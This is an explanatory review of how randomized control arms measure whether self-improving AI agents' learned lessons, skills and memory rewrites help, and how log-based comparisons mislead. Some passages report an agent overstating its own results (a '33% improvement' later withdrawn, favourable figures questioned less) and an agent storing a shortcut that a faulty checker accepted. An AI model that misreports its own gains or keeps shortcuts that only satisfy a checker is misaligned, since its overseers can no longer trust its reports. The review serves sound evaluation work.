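# Control arms in self-improving AI agents: measuring whether learned changes help, and how the measurement is lost

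## What self-improving agents change, and what a control arm is

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model reads a task, runs a command or calls other software, reads the result and takes the next step, until it finishes or gives up. The harness is the program around the model, including its prompts, stored notes, tools and control logic. Many agents now also alter parts of this system based on their earlier work, and people call them self-improving or self-evolving. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a stored record as self-evolution only when the agent uses it to update how it will act later.

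A self-improving agent's changes are meant to help, but they can also do harm. The usual way to find out whether a change helps is a randomized comparison, as in drug trials. The experimenter runs some attempts, chosen at random, without the change and compares their results with those of the attempts that include it. The attempts without the change are the control arm.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task or session. A learned change is anything a system adds or alters in itself because of earlier runs, from a one-line reminder to a new set of model weights.

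### One turn of the loop

In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that gets 100 tries at a machine-learning competition from the contest site Kaggle. On each try, the agent first chooses whether to propose a new approach, refine the current solution, or debug a failure in it. A skill picker then selects reusable lessons from a library that was empty when the task began. The coder, which is the language model in its main role, receives the task description, some standing rules, the selected lessons and a record of past tries, all within 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and writes a solution. The benchmark's evaluator runs the solution and returns a score. A skill writer then adds any lessons from the try to the library, and the next try starts with the updated library.

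*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the same cycle to three steps: grow, judge and serve. The model reads transcripts of its own runs and writes short lessons, which form a playbook. It judges which lessons help. Some or all of the lessons then go into the prompts for later tasks.

A self-improving agent can misjudge whether its own lessons help. ACE, a system that Pham and colleagues studied, has the model tag the lessons from each run as helpful or harmful. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which the agent writes code to operate nine apps, ACE produced a rule that the agent should always supply a non-empty answer when it reports a task complete. Many of the tasks expect no answer. With this rule and others like it in the prompt, the model gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, against 37.5% without them. The model had tagged the rule as helpful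 123 times and never as harmful. Pham and colleagues could see the damage only because they had also run tasks without the rules.

Loops of this kind also run on live work. Bob is an autonomous agent whose public blog about its own operation is a first-hand account, not a controlled study. *Which Lessons Actually Help AI Agents?* (Bob, 2026) describes more than 130 lessons, each a rule written to prevent a failure that had been observed. The harness inserts a lesson into a session whenever certain keywords appear. A fresh session starts every 30 minutes, picks a piece of work, does it, commits the result and exits (Bob, 2026, *How Bob's Lessons Self-Correct*). A later post, *What Actually Works in Agent Self-Improvement* (Bob), reports over 4,400 sessions in ten months and 145 lesson files. No one could work out which lessons help by reading through that many sessions.

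### What can change

Written lessons are the most common case in the recent literature on agent memory, but agents can change in several other ways. A-MEM, one of the examples in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, revises its older memories and the links between them as new experiences arrive. Other agents learn skills, which are reusable procedures and may be executable code rather than advice. Voyager, an agent from 2023, accumulates such skills and combines them into larger ones. According to *CoEvolve* (2026), EvoPrompt evolves prompts with operators borrowed from evolutionary search.

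A system can also rewrite its own program. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a single coding agent, generates modified versions of that agent's code, tests them and keeps the successful ones in an archive, from which it builds further versions. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this so that the system can also modify the part of its program that proposes modifications, while the underlying language model stays frozen. Finally, a system can change its model's weights, the numbers set during training. WebRL turns an agent's failed attempts at web tasks into a curriculum for further training.

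Some kinds of change are harder to withhold than others. A harness can leave a lesson out of one run by omitting a few lines from the prompt, and restore it in the next. Running without a weight update requires a saved copy of the old weights.

### The effect of one change

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs a week, about as many as three agents on Bob's half-hourly schedule would make, and each run ends in success or failure. The agent's self-improvement loop has just written one new lesson, and nobody knows whether the lesson helps, harms or does nothing.

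The effect of the lesson on a given run is the difference between how that run turns out with the lesson and how the same run would turn out without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives this definition in the notation of the statistician Donald Rubin. Write *Y* for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *u* for the run:

effect on run *u* = *Y*(with, *u*) − *Y*(without, *u*)

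The effect is +1 if the lesson turns a failed run into a success, −1 if it turns a success into a failure, and 0 if the run would have ended the same way without it. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so "the effect of the lesson" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the run gets instead.

Each run happens either with the lesson or without it, so we see only one of the two outcomes and cannot observe the difference between them for that run. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

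A pupil cannot take fourth grade twice, but an engineer can restore an agent's files, delete the lesson and run it again. The engineer may well object, then, that this is a problem for schools and hospitals. Holland considers a similar case, a light switch. Most people would say they know what flicking it does, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed as it was. If the light has been going on and off by itself all evening, that assumption is false, and one flick proves very little about what the switch does.

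An agent's results can vary between runs of the same task even when the agent hasn't changed. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) lists three sources of this variation: random sampling of the model's words, irregularities in how servers execute the model, and changes in the environment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 agent runs by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in which scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run was used. Scores still varied somewhat at a sampling temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove chance from the choice of words. On live work, the original run has also already merged its code or sent its email, so a rerun starts under different conditions. Repeating a task many times in each condition helps, but the engineer is then comparing two groups of runs rather than one run with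 its rerun.

That solution estimates the average effect over many runs instead of the effect on a single run. The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so the average effect is the mean outcome with the lesson minus the mean outcome without it. The two means can come from different runs, which means no run has to be done both with and without the lesson.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an all-knowing observer could sort the week's 1,000 runs like this:

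| With the lesson | Without the lesson | Runs | Effect on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| success | success | 560 | 0 |
| success | failure | 80 | +1 |
| failure | success | 40 | −1 |
| failure | failure | 320 | 0 |

If all 1,000 runs used the lesson, 640 would succeed, compared with 600 if none did. The average effect is 4 percentage points, even though the lesson makes 40 runs fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The agent's owner never sees this table. When a run with the lesson succeeds, the owner can't tell from its transcript whether it is one of the 560 that would have succeeded anyway or one of the 80 that needed the lesson.

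Random assignment recovers the lesson's average effect without the table. Before each run, the harness draws a random number and leaves the lesson out in, say, one run in ten. The roughly 900 runs with the lesson are the treatment arm, and the roughly 100 without it are the control arm. The share of runs without the lesson, here 10%, is the control rate. Because the draw doesn't depend on the task's difficulty, the day or the model, each arm receives on average the same mixture of the table's four rows. The expected result is about 576 successes in 900 treated runs (64%) and about 60 in 100 control runs (60%), a gap equal to the 4-point effect the owner wanted to measure. In any real week, chance will move both rates, the control rate more because it is based on fewer runs.

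The same run can be in the treatment arm for one lesson and the control arm for another. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) includes each skill in a trial independently at random, and scores it by the mean outcome of the trials that had it minus the mean outcome of the trials that did not. The other skills also vary at random in both groups, so the difference gives the skill's effect averaged over random combinations of the other skills. Pham and colleagues do the same with eight blocks of related lessons, each present in half of the practice runs, so they can estimate the effects of all eight from a single batch of runs.

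Assignment also has to hold for the whole run. An agent may look up the same skill several times during one task, and if the harness drew a new random number each time, the run would end up partly in both arms. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by drawing once for each skill and reusing the result on every later retrieval.

### Ablations, adoption gates and standing control arms

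People who say that they have tested whether an agent's learning works may have done any of three rather different things.

Many people have run an ablation, which Jarmak defines as removing one component and rerunning the evaluation with everything else held fixed. Tam and colleagues, for example, compared a baseline agent, which drops its oldest tries when space runs out, with five variants that each changed one mechanism. They ran all six on ten Kaggle competitions and 50 programming problems for graphics processors, with three language models. Keeping an expandable digest of every past try raised scores by 8.6% on average, deleting lessons that had gone unused for five tries in a row raised them by 4.1%, and replacing older tries with a rolling summary raised them by 0.3%. These results are good evidence about those mechanisms in that agent on those tasks, but not about lessons that other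 agents write. Operators of live systems also run one-off ablations. In *Do Behavioral Lessons Actually Help?*, Bob describes running eight test scenarios with all lessons active and again with all of them disabled.

An adoption gate is a test that a proposed change must pass before the system keeps it. Pham and colleagues end their method with a gate that scores the candidate playbooks, including an empty one, on fresh practice tasks and serves whichever scores best. Gates can work well. Average success across their experiments was 66.9 out of 100 with this procedure, compared with 55.5 with the whole playbook and 54.1 with none. But a gate measures a lesson only once, and every later run may then receive that lesson. If the lesson becomes harmful because the model, the tasks or the neighbouring lessons change, there are no runs without it to compare against. Randomisation alone doesn't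 make the measurement continue, since Pham and colleagues randomise on practice tasks and stop once they have chosen a playbook.

A standing control arm keeps a share of the real work running without the change for as long as anyone wants to know its effect. Consumer software uses a similar method, the holdback group. Spotify's *Lesson 4*, part of a course on its experimentation platform, gives an example in which 10% of users receive none of a quarter's product changes. When the quarter ends, half of them get all the changes at once and the other half serve as the control. Spotify advises setting up the next quarter's group before the current one closes, so that there is never a gap, and the platform can make the exclusion compulsory, so that no team can opt its own experiment out. This kind of holdback measures a quarter's changes as one bundle, but an agent's harness can withhold a single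 lesson from a single run. *Do Your Agent's Lessons Actually Help?* describes Bob's plan to leave out a random 10% of the lessons whose keywords match a session, because until then Bob had only correlational evidence.

Control runs on live work can mean fewer successes, because they do real tasks without a change that may help. If the lesson raises the success rate by 4 percentage points, a control arm of 100 weekly runs will have about four fewer successes a week. If the lesson instead lowers the rate by 4 points, the other 900 runs will have about 36 fewer successes each week until somebody notices.

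The owner of the 1,000 weekly runs therefore faces three questions. The first is why a control arm is needed when the agent already has records of thousands of past runs, some with the lesson and some without. The reason is confounding, since whatever brought the lesson into a run may also have affected how the run went. The second is how control arms get lost, with a rate that began at 10% drifting towards zero while the system still reports an effect. The third is how to keep a control arm in a system that edits its own prompts and code, possibly including the line that draws the random number.

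## Why records of past runs cannot show what a change did

Comparing past runs that had a lesson with past runs that lacked it costs nothing, but the answer can be badly wrong, even about whether the lesson helps or harms. The argument for random assignment has four steps:

1. How a run turns out depends on many things besides the lesson, among them the task, the model and the date.
2. Some of those things also decide whether the run gets the lesson.
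3. Runs with the lesson therefore differ from runs without it before the lesson has had any effect.
4. A random draw depends on none of those things, so on average it produces two groups that differ only in the lesson.

In most agents the task decides which lessons a run gets, because the builders wanted it that way. People write advice on merge conflicts for runs that hit merge conflicts. To see what this does to a comparison, take the owner with 1,000 runs a week, and suppose that half of them repair something broken and half build something new. Without the lesson, repairs succeed 40% of the time and new work 80% of the time. The lesson adds 4 percentage points to both. Its keywords match most repairs and few of the other runs, so the week's log looks like this:

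| Kind of run | Runs with the lesson | Successes | Runs without it | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 400 | 176 (44%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| New work | 50 | 42 (84%) | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| All | 450 | 218 (48%) | 550 | 400 (73%) |

The lesson helped with both kinds of work, and yet runs with it succeeded 24 points less often than runs without it. The gap in the log is the sum of two quantities:

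gap in the log = average effect of the lesson on the runs that had it + gap there would have been if no run had had it

In this example that is 4 − 28 = −24. The owner can compute only the left-hand side. The last term depends on how the 450 runs with the lesson would have gone without it, which no log records. If a random draw had decided which runs got the lesson, the last term would have been zero on average.

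With a longer log of 10,000 runs, the estimate would still be about −24, but with a narrower margin of error. *Experimentation Is the Missing Evaluation Layer for Agent Memory* (Romitelli, 2026) makes the same point about memory in the author's own agents, where the error is in the opposite direction and makes documents look more helpful than they are. Skilled users know which document to ask for, but they would probably have finished the task without it. A system that learns from the log attributes the effect of the user's skill to the document, and more traffic makes this wrong estimate more precise.

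### Sixteen lessons that looked harmful

The fullest account of this mistake is a post by Bob, an agent that runs on the gptme framework. *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful* covers 577 sessions and, for each lesson, compares the average score of sessions in which the lesson's keywords matched with the average score of the rest. Bob calls this leave-one-out analysis, but the comparison only sorts past sessions, and nobody withheld a lesson in any of them.

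Sixteen lessons appeared to do harm, some with p-values below 0.001 (chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times). Sessions with the lesson on verifying external actions scored 0.128 lower than sessions without it, when the average session scored only 0.140. An owner who trusted the table would have deleted this lesson, which tells the agent to check its own work. The lessons on resolving conflicts in pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) and on persisting when automated tests fail also appeared harmful.

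These lessons appear mostly in what Bob calls reactive sessions, where it answers code reviews, repairs failed builds and works through notifications. Such sessions score lower because they produce less new work, which the score rewards. The gap was real, but the lessons hadn't caused it, and the p-values couldn't show this because they only rule out chance. Bob found only one of the sixteen lessons that needed fixing, and the problem was its trigger, not its advice. That lesson, on managing copies of a code repository, had appeared in 69% of sessions because its keywords matched a list of open pull requests that the harness often puts in the prompt.

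An agent receives some lessons only after a session has gone wrong. *Why Your Recovery Lessons Look Harmful* (Bob, 2026) lists lessons whose keywords are error messages, such as the one git prints when an automatic merge fails. Sessions with the lesson on merge conflicts scored 0.203 lower than sessions without it. The conflict comes first and triggers the lesson, so the comparison wrongly attributes the harm from the conflict to the lesson.

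A self-improving agent may then act on the error. Bob chooses lessons partly by Thompson sampling, which more often offers lessons that have coincided with good outcomes. As Bob points out, such a method learns to suppress the conflict lesson, even in sessions that have conflicts. The log would not reveal the damage, because it does not record how those sessions would have gone with the lesson. Bob's stopgap is to set a minimum probability of offering such lessons.

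By April the same kind of analysis was flagging 23 lessons as harmful. *23 Harmful Lessons. Actually 2* (Bob, 2026) describes a filter that cut the list to two. Ten of the lessons it removed had been deleted as files and remained only in the history. Four were advice on choosing a strategy, which fires at the start of complicated sessions. Three matched more than 80% of sessions, which left almost nothing to compare them with, and four fired mainly in monitoring or debugging sessions.

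The filter shortens the list but doesn't estimate any lesson's effect. A harmful lesson that fired in debugging sessions would get the same label as a harmless one. Of the two lessons that remained, Bob had already retired one and suspected that the other also scored badly because its sessions were harder. The log was therefore not enough to determine whether any particular one of the 23 lessons did harm.

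Bob questioned favourable results less than unfavourable ones. The March post describes the helpful lessons as real and includes among them a lesson on checking web pages in a browser, with a gain of 0.249. In the April post, the same lesson has an effect of −0.08 and is one of the two lessons left on the harmful list. Bob attributes the negative figure to browser sessions being inherently harder, but they were presumably no easier in March. If session type can make a useful lesson look harmful, it can also make a useless one look helpful, so both figures deserve the same doubt.

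### Is it enough to sort the runs by type?

A reader could object that the log in the invented example does give the right answer if the owner compares like with like. The lesson's gap is +4 within repairs and +4 within new work, and the owner can find this without withholding the lesson from any run. Statisticians call this stratifying, and *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful* recommends it as a way to eliminate the confounding entirely.

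Comparing only sessions with the same type of work succeeds in the example because that type is the only thing that connects the lesson to the outcome, and because somebody recorded it. The same method was inconclusive on Bob's logs. In an analysis of 513 sessions, Bob compared sessions only with others in the same category, such as code, triage or monitoring. The harmful-looking effects shrank by 30 to 60%, but 24 lessons still had negative estimates. Some of those lessons may do harm, or the sessions that trigger them may have been worse to begin with than others in their category, such as a monitoring session that was already going badly. Nobody can tell from the log which explanation is right, because nobody recorded how bad each session was at the outset.

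A later analysis of 812 sessions has the same problem. It also controls for category, but a lesson on limiting the time spent choosing a task still came out at −0.358 in one period and −0.111 in the next. Bob's plausible explanation is that the lesson fires when a session is already stuck in indecision, which is not one of the categories. One could add it, but stratifying removes only the confounders that someone thought to record, while a random draw also balances those that nobody has thought of.

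No amount of sorting can fix some comparisons. The lesson on verifying external actions was present in 62% of the 513 sessions. By Bob's account, the other 38% took no external actions, so no session needed the lesson and lacked it. This violates a condition called positivity.

On a benchmark, an engineer can also remove differences in difficulty by running every task both with and without the change. *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) did this with a library of skills that the agent could search. Results were better on tasks where the agent had looked up a skill than on tasks where it had not, so the skills seemed to help. But when the tasks with a lookup were compared with runs of the same tasks without the library, results were worse with access, which shows that confounding had again reversed the sign of the apparent effect.

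The paired comparison can also mislead, because it includes only tasks "where a lookup had occurred". *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* explains this with a coin-flip example. Suppose the library is useless, so every run succeeds with probability one half with or without access to it, and the agent happens to look up a skill in exactly those runs that are going to succeed. On the tasks with a lookup, the runs with access succeeded every time and the separate runs without access succeeded half the time, so the useless library seems to add 50 percentage points. Pairing the runs by task doesn't prevent this, because the selection depends on something that happened in only one of them.

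Cho and Park describe their figure as specific to their protocol and don't claim that it is an unbiased estimate of the effect. Their two runs share a random seed, which might cancel some of the bias, though nobody knows how much.

It is reasonable to want to compare only relevant runs. Jarmak also asks that runs with memory be compared only on tasks where the memory had a real opportunity to return something useful. The safe way to do this is to randomize after the trigger fires. The harness records that the keywords matched or that the agent asked for a skill, and only then decides at random whether to supply the lesson or skill. Both arms then consist of runs in which the trigger fired, and the random choice can't depend on how well the run was going. Bob's plan to withhold 10% of matched lessons works this way.

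### A coin flip for a larger context

Bob has also reported results from before and after randomising a comparison, this time of a change to the harness rather than a lesson. In March 2026 Bob's harness began to put much more material into the prompt when a session ran on Claude Opus, the stronger of its two models. *Deconfounding Your Agent Experiments* (2026) reports the first results, in which all 14 sessions with Opus and the large context were productive, against 38% of the 8 sessions with Claude Sonnet and the ordinary context. The Opus sessions averaged 11.0 deliverables and the Sonnet sessions 2.4.

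Every Opus session had the large context and every Sonnet session had the small one, so the log could not show whether a difference in results came from the context or the model. This problem is common because developers tend to release their best prompt together with their best model, and later nobody can tell which one improved the results.

Bob added a few lines to the script that starts a session. The script draws a number from 1 to 100 and gives an Opus session the ordinary context if the number is 30 or lower. The session's record stores which group it was in. The work took about an hour, according to Bob's posts.

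Three days later there were 143 sessions. Together they still favoured the large context, with an average grade of 0.641 against 0.561. But a bug in model selection had put 20 sessions with a different model, gpt-5.4, among those with the small context, and these averaged 0.417. Bob (2026), in *When More Context Makes You Worse*, then compared only the sessions that the draw had assigned. The 93 with the large context averaged 0.641, and the 27 with the small context averaged 0.646. Within Opus alone, the averages were 0.653 and 0.651. The apparent advantage had disappeared, after briefly returning when sessions from outside the experiment were mixed in.

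This is one system's account of itself, and some of its claims go beyond its data. The early figures are shares of productive sessions and the later ones are grades, so the two gaps are on different scales. A language model assigned the grades, according to *What 693 Sessions Taught Us About Which Lessons Actually Help*. With only 27 control sessions, the result can't exclude a modest effect in either direction, although Bob calls it a complete null. The claim that the large context made sessions 25% slower matches the durations in the pooled groups, which include the 20 stray sessions. The post doesn't give times for the randomised groups, which might show the same slowdown.

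After randomising one decision, Bob made the next one from the logs. Later in the same post, Bob chooses a bundle of lessons for each kind of session, partly by comparing 293 past sessions according to which lessons were present or absent.

### Last week's runs as the control group

Suppose the owner uses no triggers, gives the new lesson to every run from Monday, and compares this week with last week. The date, rather than the task, then decides which runs have the lesson, so the comparison is valid only if nothing else changed over the weekend.

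Bose and Kuang (2021), two engineers at Google, tested an assumption of this kind in *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics*. They had two robot arms move identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times over more than five months, with the same software and model throughout. They used the last two weeks as the baseline, and only one earlier period was statistically indistinguishable from it. Someone who didn't know the model was unchanged would have concluded that an excellent model ran in weeks 13 and 14 and a poor one in weeks 9 and 10. More trials would have made the false differences look more certain. When Bose and Kuang divided the same trials into groups at random instead of by date, every group matched the baseline.

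The software around an agent changes all the time, often without the agent's owner knowing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports on three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in March and April 2026. One, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Another, on March 26, was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. This made the model seem forgetful and repetitive, according to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Simon Willison's *24th April 2026* (2026). Each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, while the model's weights stayed the same.

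An owner who gave a Claude Code agent a new lesson on March 4 and compared the following week with the previous one would have measured the combined effect of the lesson and the lower effort. According to Bob's posts, some of its sessions use the Claude Code harness, and most of the comparisons above date from the same March. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's changes affected Bob's figures, but a log sorted by lesson cannot rule it out. If the arms had run concurrently, the lower effort would have applied to both and cancelled out of the difference, unless the lesson's effect depended on the effort level.

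The difficulty of the tasks can also change during a run. WebArena is a benchmark of 812 web-browsing tasks, which researchers usually run in numerical order. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) plots the success rate of an agent without memory along that order. The agent passed about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after task 150. An agent that saved lessons as it worked would have few of them during the easier early tasks and many by the harder later ones. Its log would show success falling as its memory grew, even if the memory had no effect.

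### Gains that don't repeat

Ye and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the published gains from memory hold up, and they tested two established methods. Agent Workflow Memory summarises successful runs into short workflows and puts all the workflows in the prompt. ReasoningBank writes more general insights from both successes and failures, and retrieves those that seem relevant to the next task. Published results usually come from a single pass through a benchmark in its default order. Ye and colleagues made three complete passes for each condition, starting from an empty memory each time, and repeated the WebArena passes with the tasks in two shuffled orders. The model was GPT-5-mini, and the control was a version of the agent without memory.

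On WebArena in the default task order, ReasoningBank raised the pass rate from 54.8% to 56.3% over three passes per condition, a gain that chance alone could easily produce (p = 0.23). Ye and colleagues then ran three more passes per condition, and the averages over all six were 54.2% without ReasoningBank and 55.6% with it (p = 0.07). With the tasks shuffled, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7%, four to five points below the agent with no memory, and Agent Workflow Memory did no better.

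The original ReasoningBank result on WebArena was a gain of 7.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 684 of the benchmark's 812 tasks. Ye and colleagues tested the same model on all 812 tasks with a different agent harness, and found a gain of 2.0 points in the default task order and a loss of 1.0 point in a shuffled order. But on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images, ReasoningBank stayed slightly ahead of the control in every order.

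Scores also varied a good deal between identical passes. On the WebArena tasks that use GitLab, the best and worst passes differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across all sites and both methods, memory increased the spread in 17 of 24 cases with GPT-5-mini. The pattern was weaker with other models (5 of 12 cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro), so the safer conclusion is that the spread is large with or without memory.

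A lesson saved early in a pass can affect many later tasks. When a map site failed to load its directions, the agent estimated the driving time from the straight-line distance, using the haversine formula. The checker marked some of these answers correct, and the shortcut went into memory. The earlier this happened in a pass, the more often later tasks retrieved it. Two passes that start identically can therefore end with different lessons. Withholding lessons at random within one pass would measure only the effect of the lessons saved during that pass, so an owner who wants to know whether the method works in general needs several passes.

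A smaller example is Bob's test of eight scenarios with all lessons on or all off. On April 7, 2026, Bob passed seven of the eight in each condition. That evening, with a ninth scenario added, Bob passed nine with lessons and six without, and published this as a 33% improvement. The next day, two repetitions each gave the same number of passes in both conditions, eight in one repetition and seven in the other. Bob (2026) withdrew the claim in *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate*.

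The first of those tests also shows how easily a reader can find meaning in noise. Both conditions had the same total, but a different scenario failed in each. Bob took this as a sign that the lessons were doing something. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* gives a formula for checking whether chance could explain such a result. If two independent runs of a task have the same chance *p* of passing, the chance that the first passes and the second fails is *p*(1 − *p*). With eight scenarios and *p* = 7/8, about 0.9 scenarios would be expected to pass only with the lessons and 0.9 only without them, even if the lessons did nothing, which is close to the one of each that Bob saw.

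Random assignment doesn't remove this kind of noise, but it makes the noise affect both arms alike, so repeating the runs reduces it, as it would not reduce confounding. The number of control runs needed can be calculated.

### When the score itself is wrong

Randomising also does not correct a badly measured outcome. Romitelli's database stores success as a single yes or no, and he admits that it does not record who decides the answer or on what evidence. If the user decides, the skill that he controlled for by randomising can still bias the score, and the biased result may appear statistically significant.

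Bob's posts describe the session score in three ways: as a reflection of the commits, pull requests and code changes a session produced, as the operator's judgment of whether the session was productive, and as a grade given by a language model. The average is 0.140 in one March post and around 0.6 in another, so these are very unlikely to be the same measure. The choice of measure affects what the results for individual lessons mean. Bob's lesson on the format of commit messages has one of the most consistent positive effects in the logs. If a model grades the sessions and gives higher grades for tidy commit messages, a perfectly randomised trial could confirm that the lesson raises the grade without showing whether the code improved.

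A faulty score can also cause an agent to write a lesson. One WebArena task asks how much a customer spent on a certain day. The agent found no orders and answered "$0.00", which was correct. The benchmark's checker compared this answer with "0", found no match, and marked the run as a failure. The agent then wrote a lesson that missing orders may be under another account or a guest purchase. A control arm scored by the same checker would give an unbiased estimate of how that lesson changes the checker's scores.

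## What the control run should leave out

Random assignment determines which runs go into the control arm, but the experimenter still has to choose what those runs get in place of the learned change. The same change can raise the success rate compared with one alternative and lower it compared with another, and both results can be correct.

Suppose the agent with 1,000 runs a week has saved 40 lessons and rewrites the collection every night. Its owner could set up a control run in at least five ways, each for estimating a different quantity, called the estimand.

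| The control run gets | Estimand: the average difference made by | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| no learned material | all the lessons together | whether to keep the learning system |
| every lesson except one | that lesson, on top of the others | whether to delete the lesson |
| irrelevant text of the same length and form | the content of the lessons, apart from their length | whether the lessons contain useful information |
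| raw transcripts of past runs | distilling transcripts into lessons | whether to write lessons at all |
| the previous version of the collection | the latest rewrite | whether to accept or undo the rewrite |

An owner can't tell much about whether to delete one lesson by comparing a run with all 40 lessons to a run with none, because the other 39 could account for the whole difference.

Lessons also take computation that the owner could use in other ways. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* distinguishes the effect of switching a component on, including the extra computation, from its effect when both arms have the same budget. The review cites a study by Hajimiri and colleagues of web agents that gather reusable material as they work. Their advantage over a plain agent could disappear when the plain agent had 15 steps per task instead of 10 and a trimmed view of each page.

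### Lessons, transcripts or neither

Tests of distilled lessons against raw transcripts give the clearest case of two controls that disagree. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ran agents in three simulated environments (household chores, online shopping and simple science experiments) with three language models. One agent had no memory. The others could retrieve transcripts of their past runs, lessons that the model had distilled from past runs, or both. After ten rounds of practice, Wang and colleagues froze each memory and tested the agents on new tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of environment and model, the success rates were:

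| | No lessons | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| No transcripts | 40.6% | 49.0% |
| Transcripts | 53.5% | 49.3% |

On these tasks, lessons raised success by about 8 points for an agent with no other memory, but lowered it by about 4 points for an agent that already had transcripts.

The loss may have come partly from lack of space. All the memories had the same context budget, so in the agent with both, a lesson could take the place of a transcript. The averages also hide exceptions, such as the Gemma model on the science tasks, where the agent with both memories scored 56.3%, higher than the agents with only one. The agent without memory was a standard baseline called ReAct rather than one cell of a planned two-by-two experiment, so its lower score may have other causes too.

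Wang and colleagues propose a design that keeps the transcripts, writes new guidance for a task when past results favour it, and discards the guidance afterwards. Its success rate averaged 59.9%. When they changed the design to store the guidance for later tasks, success fell in all four settings, in the worst case from 54.7% to 26.7%. In these tests, distilled guidance did harm mainly when the agent kept it for other tasks.

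Repeatedly rewriting an agent's memory can leave it worse off than having no memory. In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang selected 19 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model then worked through the same puzzles with the correct solutions supplied and rewrote what it saw into lessons. With those lessons, it solved only about half of the puzzles. (Zhang's page gives 54% as the remaining accuracy in one place and as the failure rate in another.) Because the puzzles were chosen for a perfect score, the score could only stay the same or fall, so chance may explain part of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

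The solutions were correct, so Zhang blames the rewriting. In a puzzle about recolouring the largest object, the first version of one lesson gave "max size" as the property to look for. Fifty rounds later, the lesson referred only to an unspecified numeric attribute of each object. When Zhang restricted an agent to one kind of memory at a time, distilled lessons never beat having no memory, while raw episodes recovered nearly all of the gain.

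The same experiments show why the previous version and an empty memory are different controls. In the science environment, the score rose for about the first 20 updates, then fell until the hundredth, ending below the score without memory. For a while after the peak, the agent still scored higher than it did without memory, so an owner who compared it only with an empty memory would have kept accepting harmful updates. On the shopping tasks, one memory method scored 0.64 after 8 examples and 0.20 after 128. The score without memory was also 0.20, so comparing the final memory with an empty one would show no effect, while comparing it with its earlier version would show a large loss.

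Comparing each version only with the one before it has a different weakness. Fifty updates that each lower performance by half a percentage point would each look harmless, but together they would lower it by 25 points. An owner who wants to catch both problems needs to compare against an older saved version as well as the latest one.

### Irrelevant text of the same length

Lessons make the prompt longer, and extra text can distract a model whatever its content. A placebo control separates the two effects by giving the control run irrelevant material of the same length and form. The total effect of the lessons then splits into two parts:

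lessons − nothing = (lessons − placebo) + (placebo − nothing)

The first bracket is the effect of the content and the second is the effect of adding that much text.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested all three conditions. A Gemini model wrote one skill each for cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing reports, and nobody edited them. Huang gave 56 tasks to each of nine model configurations, three times each, and counted a task as passed if at least two of the three attempts passed. The skills lengthened the average prompt from 287 to 1,293 tokens. The placebo was a set of instructions about setting up office supplies, laid out like the real skills and within 1% of their length.

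The pass rate was 67.5% with the skills, 66.9% with the office-supply placebo and 68.3% with neither. These rates give −0.8 = 0.6 + (−1.4) in the equation above. The skills look slightly harmful compared with nothing and slightly useful compared with the placebo, but chance could easily produce any of the three differences. The 95% interval for the skills' effect compared with nothing runs from −3.8 to +2.0 points, so the study rules out a large average benefit but not a small one.

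The placebo helps explain the results on the 14 data-cleaning tasks, where the pass rate fell from 57.1% without a skill to 50.8% with one. Some of the drop may have come from cases Huang found in which the skill contradicted the task. In one, the model was told to fill in missing ages with the median but copied the previous value down, following the skill's general notes. However, the pass rate also fell to 52.4% with the office-supply text, which couldn't contradict the tasks, so most of the drop may have come from the extra text or from chance.

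Irrelevant instructions, unlike a sugar pill, can mislead a model, so Huang declines to call the office-supply text a harmless placebo. If a placebo is especially distracting, real lessons will look good by comparison. An owner should therefore run an empty control as well, and shouldn't keep the lessons just because they beat the placebo.

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a library of 216,938 skills against a placebo. For each task, a keyword search picked three skills from the library, while the placebo arm received three fixed, irrelevant skills of matching length. The tasks were mostly algorithms and data processing. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% of 1,979 tasks with no skills, 83% with the retrieved skills and 84% with the placebo. That is 77 fewer tasks with the retrieved skills and 57 fewer with the placebo. Three other models showed smaller differences or none, and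 no model did reliably better with retrieved skills than with irrelevant ones. Without the placebo arm, someone might have concluded that the skills contained bad advice. The results suggest that on tasks the models could already do, almost any extra text lowered the pass rate slightly, and by about the same amount.

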